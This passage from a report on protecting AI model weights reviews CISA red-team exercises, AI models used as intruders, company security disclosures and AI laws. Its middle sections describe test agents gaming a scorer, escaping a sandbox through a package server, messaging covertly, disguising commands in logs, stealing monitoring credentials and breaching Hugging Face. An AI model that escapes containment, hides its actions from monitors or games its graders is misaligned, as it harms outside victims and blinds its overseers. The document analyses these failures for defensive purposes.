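RAND accepts part of the objection and advises organisations at the lower security levels to use established products, because security tools they build themselves are more likely to introduce flaws than to fix them. It considers more custom work justified from SL3 upwards, but on top of well-established infrastructure.

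However, some layers make a system simpler. A default-deny rule removes connections, and an enclave server with only a few approved programs has less software to attack. A low-bandwidth cable adds no software. The objection applies mostly to agents and management systems that need wide access. A company can reduce that danger by giving each agent only the permissions it needs and testing updates on a few machines first.

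Using different suppliers also means that staff have to learn and maintain two products. At the fictional company, that extra work is easier to justify for the five machines on the route to the weights than for all 2,000. The SL5 draft is similarly selective. It requires different suppliers for the two encryptors on links between sites, but calls for a diverse supply base in general only where feasible.

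Expert opinion is of limited help in deciding which layer to drop. The specialists whom RAND interviewed agreed more about which measures to include at each security level than about which contribute most to security. A developer that wants to simplify its defences therefore needs evidence from its own systems. For every exercise and real incident, it can record the type of attack and each layer that failed, including layers behind the one that stopped the intruder. With enough of these records, it can see which layers fail together and which one catches attacks that all the others miss.

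## What attack exercises and real intrusions show

Few organisations publish records of attack exercises or real intrusions. CISA's reports on its red-team exercises against large organisations are among the most useful. The most detailed account of a real intrusion is of a July 2026 case in which AI agents broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and into another company's servers.

### CISA's red-team exercises

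In 2022 a large critical infrastructure operator with several sites asked CISA to test its defences. CISA (2023) describes the organisation's security as mature. The red team still gained persistent access, moved between sites and reached systems next to the ones the organisation most wanted to protect. The defenders never detected the team, even when it tried to provoke a response.

Multifactor authentication did more than network boundaries to stop the red team. AHA's *CISA Red Team Shares Key Findings to Improve Monitoring and Hardening* (2023), a copy of CISA's summary for American hospitals, reports that multifactor authentication prompts kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team had a workable plan to get into another but ran out of time, a limit that a real intruder would not have had.

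CISA (2024) describes a harder test from early 2023, in which the red team imitated state hackers over a long period without warning the federal agency it was attacking. The team took full control of a group of servers running the Solaris operating system, but could not move from there into the agency's Windows network because it had no Windows credentials. It then got into the Windows network separately, through an employee, and found unprotected administrator credentials. These gave it access to the entire Windows network, and it also crossed into a partner organisation that the agency's systems trusted. The defenders noticed none of this during the exercise's first phase.

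One of the agency's networks had hardly any boundaries, but one boundary did hold because the credentials were separate. This supports giving a weight enclave its own accounts. CISA also found that the agency did not collect, keep and analyse its logs effectively and looked mainly for known signs of attack. CISA recommended stronger segmentation and a record of normal traffic, programs and sign-ins, so that defenders could investigate anything unusual.

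CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from November 2024, describes a red team exercise at another critical infrastructure organisation. According to the news site MeriTalk, the red team got in through a tool left over from another company's security test. The team then crossed the buffer zone between the internet and the internal network, took control of the Windows network and reached several sensitive systems. The organisation discovered some of the early activity but did not respond promptly to the suspicious traffic.

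CISA criticised this organisation for relying too heavily on EDR and having too few protections in the network. When the EDR software on individual machines missed the team, little else could stop it. Comparing the server with a gold image would probably have exposed the leftover tool before the exercise began.

### AI models as intruders

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version of the model did so in six of ten in May. The sample is too small to establish an improvement, because if both versions were equally capable, nine successes in 20 attempts would still split at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. But even three successes show that a model can complete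 a long series of intrusion steps.

AISI's network had no active defenders, so no one would have expelled the model after an alert. If each step on a defended network carried a 5% chance of the intruder being caught and removed, only 0.95<sup>32</sup>, or about 19%, of attempts would escape detection through all 32 steps. A 60% success rate would then fall to about 12%, but ten independent attempts would still have a 71% chance of at least one success.

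In November 2025 Anthropic published an account of an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002 and considers sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The group relied mostly on widely available tools, and Claude sometimes reported obtaining credentials that did not work.

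Anthropic noticed the campaign in September 2025 by monitoring use of its own service. This supports centralised monitoring by model providers, but such monitoring would not help against an attacker who runs a model on private machines. The account doesn't describe the targets' defences, so it cannot show whether segmentation or allowlisting protected the organisations that the group failed to enter.

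### One shared server in OpenAI's test environment

In July 2026, an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, started inside OpenAI's network. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release, could attack software. It ran the models as agents, programs in which a model works towards a goal by issuing its own commands, and switched off safeguards that would normally stop them from carrying out attacks. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

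*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigation found that the agents were trying to cheat on their tasks, mainly by learning how the automated scorer worked. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt took part for Redwood Research.

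Many of the tasks may have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. More persistent agents were more likely to look for a way round the rules.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet, so the containers, the isolated environments in which they ran commands, had no direct connection to it. Some tasks needed extra software, so the containers could request packages from an internal server that was able to download from the internet. On 9 July, OpenAI's default-deny network controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly. The agent then got out through the package server by exploiting a flaw unknown to the server's supplier.

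OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents all used the same package server. They could leave messages there with the access they already had for installing software, without exploiting any flaw. Like shared storage on a research cluster, the server let them communicate in a way that a count of direct connections would not include.

At Hugging Face, the weak boundary was between users' files and the company's own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset made the server processing it run commands. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. They went from one server to administrator-level access across clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI, and ran code on 41 servers in all. They also used a stolen key for the company's private network to get past the network rules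 that protected its source code.

Some internal boundaries held. One agent used a server's temporary credentials to request secrets from the rest of a cluster, but the request was denied. Another agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's private source code, but the change never reached production. Hugging Face also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

During the incident, agents replaced a trusted software image in OpenAI's package server with their own image under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any job ran it, but the report does not attribute this to an allowlist. An allowlist would have blocked the substitute if it identified images by hash rather than by name. Allowlisting would have been less effective against the first commands at Hugging Face, because they ran inside a program that the company needed for its ordinary work.

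### Alerts that did not stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI's own report gives the following sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued both activities in June |
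| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that they need not stop the test |
| 5 July | An alert followed the package server's failure the night before | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, rebuilt the server and restricted its use; cyber tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual requests involving the package server's accounts | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

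The monitoring tools raised an alert on 27 June, and responders identified the test, the message board and the use of the package server to reach other systems. They probably found the alert less alarming because a hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking. The important question was whether the activity had left the space OpenAI had set aside for it. A detector for such tests should therefore give most weight to any contact outside the assigned target, however ordinary it looks.

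OpenAI responded much more strongly on 5 July, but treated the problem mainly as a compromised server. It removed the shared credential from new jobs and blocked the flaws it had found. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the messages between agents were. The repairs did not remove the risky connection, and agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after it came online at 01:16 on 6 July.

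Another eleven and a half days passed before the alert of 19 July. By then the attack on Hugging Face was over, and a new group of agents was taking control of parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Some of them regained administrator access with signing material that earlier agents had left on the package server. A thorough clean-up must therefore include changing any keys an intruder may have copied, as well as rebuilding machines.

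The monitoring tool raised that alert at 12:03. At 14:43 agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. At 16:48 an agent created an administrator account, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the tests. OpenAI does not report that the agents used the sensor credentials to interfere with monitoring. But one store of secrets contained keys to both the package server and the system that monitored it, so an attacker who compromised that store could have disabled more than one layer of protection.

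Hugging Face detected its intrusion more quickly, early in the week of 13 July, using language models that sorted security alerts and connected related signals. The last attacker action the company recovered was at 14:14 UTC that Monday, about 46 hours after agents first ran a command on one of its servers. This is encouraging evidence for automated triage, but Hugging Face has not published how many false alarms the system raises or how many attacks it misses.

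The two companies did not know at first that they were investigating the same case. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so.

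### The records behind the timeline

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 attacker actions by matching the agents' logs with records from its own processing servers, programming interface and containers, according to its timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The agents had directed the campaign from a hijacked machine at another company, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion.

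This was partly luck, because a careful intruder might have erased the logs on the hijacked machine and left Hugging Face with only its own records. Those would show what happened on its servers but might reveal much less about the preparation elsewhere. A developer should plan its logging as if it will recover nothing from the attacker.

The agents had encrypted many of their commands. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack material. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines. It says the analysis took hours instead of days and that none of the stolen credentials left its network. Having such a model ready would be especially useful in an isolated enclave, where analysts could not use an outside service.

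OpenAI's logs included the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. Wijk and colleagues received about 1,300 transcripts with this text, along with the messages from the main board, so they could see why an agent acted as well as what it did. Investigators of human intruders rarely have a comparable record.

In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had made some commands appear different from the ones that actually ran. OpenAI says that no manipulation it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. Both can be true, because a log may accurately record the command an agent typed even though the agent had arranged for the machine to do something else. Records from the network or the operating system can expose the difference.

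Wijk and colleagues saw only small-scale deception of this kind, but they acknowledge other gaps. Their data left out a small part of the agents' communication and activity. The three researchers could not read all the transcripts in their six days at OpenAI's offices, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their account of the broad course of events is well supported, but their figures for the exact share of agents that behaved in a particular way are less certain.

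Wijk and colleagues also did not test OpenAI's account of its own response. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. They say the agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not examine the earlier training incidents, the attack on OpenAI's infrastructure or the company's investigation. The evidence about the missed alerts, the most useful for judging centralised monitoring, therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

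### Repairs at both companies

OpenAI first stopped ExploitGym, then blocked all outbound network access from the affected research environment and removed the package server from it. High-risk agents must now run inside virtual machines, and OpenAI is putting separate layers of network isolation around them at the virtual machine and at the cluster. Additional controls should prevent a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries.

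The same agents are also no longer allowed to reach the internet through another system. This rules out two-step routes, which can exist even when a network diagram shows no direct connection. When a task needs outside material, OpenAI plans to provide stored copies through a restricted service. That service will need the same scrutiny as the package server, since agents will have good reason to probe it.

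To improve monitoring, OpenAI is adding decoys, sensors on its servers and automated tests of whether its controls still work. It is also extending automated review of agents' chains of thought to training and evaluation. OpenAI says its current review system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but the company developed and assessed the system after it knew what to look for.

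In June, staff investigated and let the test continue, so a better alert would not have been enough. OpenAI has therefore also changed what happens after an alert about an agent's reasoning. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, a one-hour response would have stopped the tests at about 13:03, well before the agents read the 956 secrets. Pausing a test causes little enough disruption that some false alarms are acceptable.

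Hugging Face closed the flaws in its dataset processing, replaced credentials and introduced stricter admission checks on its clusters. SANS's *SEC536*, a course page on testing AI systems, says the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Hugging Face also changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. This change matters because most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also fell on weekends.

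Anthropic, like OpenAI, lost control of such tests. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. A configuration error can open a boundary without anyone finding a flaw in the software, so before every risky evaluation a developer should test from inside each environment that it cannot reach the internet.

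### What stays out of the published record

An organisation has to explain an intrusion that harmed other people, but it has little reason to announce that a firewall rule worked. Suppose 100 organisations with all three controls each face one serious attack, and the controls stop 80 of the attacks early. If the organisations publish one of the 80 successes and ten of the 20 failures, the controls fail in ten of the 11 published cases (91%), although their true failure rate is 20%. Readers can therefore use published cases to learn how a control fails, but not to estimate how often it fails.

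CISA's exercises avoid part of this problem because its teams also report the barriers that stopped them. But many of the organisations volunteered, and volunteers may take security more seriously than average or already suspect that they have a problem. Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026) covers two more critical infrastructure organisations that asked CISA for a test. CISA also chooses which exercises to describe publicly.

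The cases are good evidence of where segmentation is weak. Intruders advanced through shared services, trusted partners and credentials that gave access to too many systems. However, the cases do not show how many other attempts segmentation stopped, and no organisation ran the same attack with and without it. Late discovery may mean that the machines recorded nothing, that a detector missed the log entries or that staff misread an alert, and a better detector would help with only some of these failures. The exercise in CISA's 2024 advisory on the federal agency points to poor log collection and analysis, whereas the delay at OpenAI came largely from decisions made after alerts.

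There is even less evidence on binary allowlisting. None of these accounts describes how a strictly enforced allowlist performed across a whole intrusion. The victims of the successful attacks may not have used allowlisting on the machines concerned, so those attacks do not show that it is ineffective. Nor can every failed attack be attributed to it.

The cases also do not test an egress limit on model weights. The largest single file that OpenAI reports its agents taking through Hugging Face's systems was 731 MB, less than 1% of the 100 GB that a thief might need to take from the fictional developer. A small file was enough because the agents were looking for information about a test.

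Better records of failed and minor attempts would make these comparisons easier. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log agent misbehaviour systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious incidents, or at least review the company's investigation. METR has already documented dozens of other incidents across the major developers. If companies also recorded the attempts their boundaries blocked, and how many agents made no attempt, outsiders could begin to calculate failure rates.

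## What developers have put in place, and what standards and laws ask

Until developers publish such records, outsiders have to judge the developers' defences mainly by company disclosures, which they can compare with RAND's benchmarks and, more recently, with the law.

### Where RAND places the three controls

RAND lists measures for each of its security levels, and each level includes the measures from all lower levels. The table shows the level at which each of the three controls, or a weaker form of it, first appears.

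| Level | Segmentation and isolation | Control over programs | Logging and monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Firewall that inspects application traffic | Reputation check before adopting important software; antivirus | Log of which account read the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Weights only on servers; separate guest network | Deadlines for security updates | Log of all sensitive interactions that nobody can edit |
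| SL3 | Few, centrally managed weight locations on dedicated machines | Software inventory; known problem programs blocked; gold-image comparisons | Automated anomaly detection; manual checks of samples; decoys |
| SL4 | Isolated weight storage; hardware limit on output | Strict allowlisting, especially in sandboxes | Logs protected by hardware; anomaly detection across those logs |
| SL5 | Completely isolated network, except for production use | Software only from the developer or an extremely reliable source | No new measure |

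Monitoring comes first in this scheme and allowlisting last. At SL3, a developer tracks all its software and blocks programs known to be a problem. Allowlisting, which blocks every program that has not been approved, starts only at SL4. Anthropic introduced it on staff devices at an earlier stage, under a standard that does not cover state attackers who target the company specifically.

RAND points to existing US government standards for some of the detail. SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which applies to contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. SL4 adds FedRAMP High, a standard for cloud services used by federal agencies, and SL5 requires protection equivalent to that given to Top Secret material.

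RAND describes its security level benchmarks as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that claims to meet SL3 is therefore relying on its own judgement, or that of an assessor it has chosen.

A separate RAND table of controls for model weights recommends segmenting the systems that process the weights, isolating the storage, and making regular backups, though each backup is another copy to protect. The table does not include allowlisting or log collection.

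### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 covers more than 100 new controls, including network segmentation, binary allowlisting on employees' devices, and central logging of security events with automated analysis and alerts. Anthropic describes most of these measures only briefly, saying that security professionals already know them. As a result, outsiders can't tell from the report where its network boundaries are.

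Anthropic's earlier plan, a non-binding list of safeguards from October 2024, is more specific. It remains in the update history for the Responsible Scaling Policy, the voluntary policy behind ASL-3 (Anthropic, 2026). The company intended to enforce allowlisting on every endpoint, store its major security logs in a SIEM and give researchers tools that work without direct access to the weights. Staff would have to define new production infrastructure in code, and the security team would review changes to it. This review would help segmentation because someone could question a new network rule before it took effect.

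By May 2025 Anthropic had allowlisting and central logging in place, but it did not claim to have covered every endpoint.

Anthropic also requires partners that host its models to apply equivalent controls, including logical separation, audit logs, code review by several people and access approval. Anthropic does not list allowlisting, although the general requirement for equivalent controls might cover it.

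Anthropic had expected to need 5% to 10% of its employees for security. In May 2025 the share was 5.2%, including people in "security-adjacent roles". The same share of the fictional developer's 1,000 employees would be 52 people, who would maintain the firewall rules and the allowlist, review code and answer alerts at night.

Anthropic narrowed the standard and activated it in the same month. From 14 May 2025 the standard excluded every insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic calls this group "sophisticated insiders". The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing were also out of scope.

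### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy that contained the ASL-3 standard. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy required safety and security measures for each level of capability. Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not introduce these measures before a model reached the next level.

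Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) discusses the AI Safety Levels in an appendix. The main text now focuses on a roadmap of safety goals and on reports that estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. In an April 2026 update, Anthropic clarified that it may still pause development when the policy does not require it.

The rewrite leaves outsiders with fewer fixed security promises to check Anthropic's conduct against, though it is not evidence that the company removed any of its controls. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for its decisions and then decides for itself whether the argument is good.

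A second update in April 2026 partly answers this objection. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can now request an outside review of the risk reports and approve the reviewers. How much a review reveals about firewalls or allowlists will depend on how closely the reviewers look at them.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said in a June 2024 post that its research clusters blocked outgoing connections by default and allowed only listed paths. Several people had to approve access to storage that held sensitive weights, and private network links reduced the storage's exposure to the internet.

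Outsiders can learn little from such a list about the permitted paths. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out through one of those paths, the package server. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the incident is more informative because it explains which barriers failed and how the company repaired them. The outside investigators did not test those repairs.

Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends a security level, based on RAND's scale, for each dangerous capability. It doesn't specify which controls the company will use to reach that level. Engineers can therefore change a control without rewriting the policy, but outsiders can't tell from the framework whether the company uses binary allowlisting.

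### What auditors and graders have looked at

Anthropic holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. For SOC 2 Type 2, an auditor tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. ISO 27001 covers how a company manages information security. Neither is specific to model weights, and the public cannot learn from a certificate how many laptops, for example, are exempt from the allowlist.

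Outside auditors examined the initial design of the ASL-3 controls and, according to Anthropic, suggested important improvements. The company also pays outside testers to attack its systems. Its May 2025 report included none of the detailed results, so the public has only Anthropic's account of what the auditors and testers found.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the published safety commitments of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The researchers, from the organisation SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Security against theft falls under "risk treatment", together with safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe.

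| | Overall score | Risk treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% |
| Median of the 12 companies | 18% | 21% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues want each framework to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable test of the defences. The fictional developer could promise, for example, that once a model passes a certain test of biological-weapons skills, the zone holding its weights will send out no more than 50 GB a year. An auditor could check that limit, but not a promise of "appropriate" security. The researchers found that companies often wrote "may consider" or "as appropriate", and promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them.

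The scores show more about how far outsiders can hold a company to account than about how hard its weights would be to steal. A developer with excellent controls would score badly if it didn't publish them, while a detailed policy would earn a good score even if the developer ignored it. The researchers acknowledge this and cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the document describing its evaluations, despite a commitment to share the results.

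Rankings also depend heavily on the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which predates the 2026 rewrite.

### What the laws require

The EU's AI Act places obligations on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, which requires it to give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

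Under the code's safety and security chapter, signatories set a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. An appendix lists measures for reaching it, though a company may substitute others that achieve the same objectives. The listed measures include zero trust, a guest network separate from the work network and rate limits on interfaces to the weights. For monitoring, the appendix lists EDR or intrusion detection, with a security team to handle the alerts. Developers must also authorise the software that may access unreleased weights, which comes close to allowlisting inside an enclave, but the code does not require an allowlist on every laptop.

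California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their cybersecurity practices for protecting unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law does not name segmentation, central monitoring or allowlisting.

Developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give developers a reason to word their frameworks vaguely. If the fictional developer exempts 20 laptops from allowlisting, it violates a framework that promises allowlisting on every laptop, but probably not one that promises "suitable controls on employee devices".

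SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The definition of such an incident includes theft of the weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovers a theft before anyone has misused the model may therefore have no duty to report it under that part of the definition, even though an early warning would be most useful then.

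New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows a similar model. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks, including their approach to cybersecurity, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also lets developers choose their own controls.

This restraint has some justification, because a law that required allowlisting on laptops could become outdated, or could push a company to spend money on that when its real weakness was a package server. The EU code offers a workable compromise by naming specific measures and letting companies substitute equivalent ones. But a company that does so has to show that its substitute is equivalent, and someone competent has to check.

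### Slower work and growing lists of exceptions

Security specialists often disagree about these controls because of how much they disrupt work. RAND expects SL4 to require significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience and efficiency than the lower levels. Its experts disagreed most about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would substantially affect productivity, collaboration and company culture. At SL5, for example, staff could not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical fault.

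Limiting access to the weights is one of the most burdensome measures. RAND's limits at SL3 (100 people for output-limited access, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies) would leave 100 to 170 people with some form of access, depending on how much the groups overlap. That is well above the low tens that some of RAND's experts considered essential, so RAND's suggestion is a compromise.

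The number of people matters because any one of them could turn dishonest or lose control of their account. If each has a hypothetical, independent 0.1% chance of this per year, the yearly chance that it happens to at least one person is about 2% for 20 people and about 16% for 170. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of a smaller group if the extra 150 people can each take out only a little data. RAND's limits on the number of people reflect this and are lowest for those who can copy the whole file.

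Requiring a second person's approval also takes time, though perhaps less than critics fear. If 100 researchers each make two requests a day and a colleague spends three minutes on each, approvals take ten hours a day across the company. A greater danger is that colleagues who get many routine requests will stop reading them. Fewer requests, each for a clearly defined task, would make the check more useful.

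Exceptions to security rules are harder to see in a budget. Suppose the fictional company grants ten each month, for urgent deadlines or old software, and closes eight. After two years it has 48 open exceptions, and the people who approved the first ones may have left. Anthropic plans to track whether staff resolve exceptions on time, which addresses this kind of backlog. Expiry dates also help, provided renewal requires a new decision.

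### The cloud provider as an insider

Renting computers saves a developer much of the work of securing them. RAND notes that organisations gain a variety of protections by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and its SL1 relies on the guards at providers' data centres. By SL3, RAND calls for a cloud network dedicated to sensitive data, and for machines that the developer shares with no other organisation. It also says that no third-party service should have access to the weights, which is difficult to reconcile with selling a model through another company's cloud.

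Habryka (November 2025) argued publicly, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that a developer's weights are no more secure than its cloud providers. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires protection against corporate espionage teams. Its weights sit in many data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, and Habryka inferred from a new partnership that Microsoft would host them too. He argued that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could extract the weights. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its policy, though he did not consider the choice especially reckless.

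Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every environment where it deployed its models, with no exceptions for cloud partners. He later pointed to the May 2025 change that excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the scenario was out of scope for the same reason. He understood "insider" to include people at partner companies with authorised access, which he considered close to CISA's definition. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, and said his main concern at this level of AI capability was individuals or small groups of terrorists.

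Habryka answered that almost nobody he had asked read the word that way. As he understood Anthropic's definition, it could cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed this because he did not think thousands of people at partners had authorised access to the weights. His impression was that partner employees who could reach the machines but lacked that authorisation were still in scope, and that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know every detail of how it had vetted its partners.

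Habryka has the stronger argument about the policy's wording. A reader would not naturally take an executive at another company to be Anthropic's insider, and Karnofsky said he would push for a clarification or revision. Neither side's public evidence settles whether the weights were exposed, since Habryka reasoned from general knowledge of data centres and Anthropic declined to discuss specific partnerships. Habryka put the chance that any of the three companies would consider such a theft worth the risk within a year at about 6%.

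The three controls offer little protection against a provider that controls the hardware, because it can bypass the developer's firewall rules, allowlist and logging software. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this, but Habryka noted that most of the measures in Anthropic's paper on the subject were not yet standard practice in data centres. A developer could instead build its own data centres, but it would then have to provide the guards, maintenance and vetted staff that its provider now supplies.
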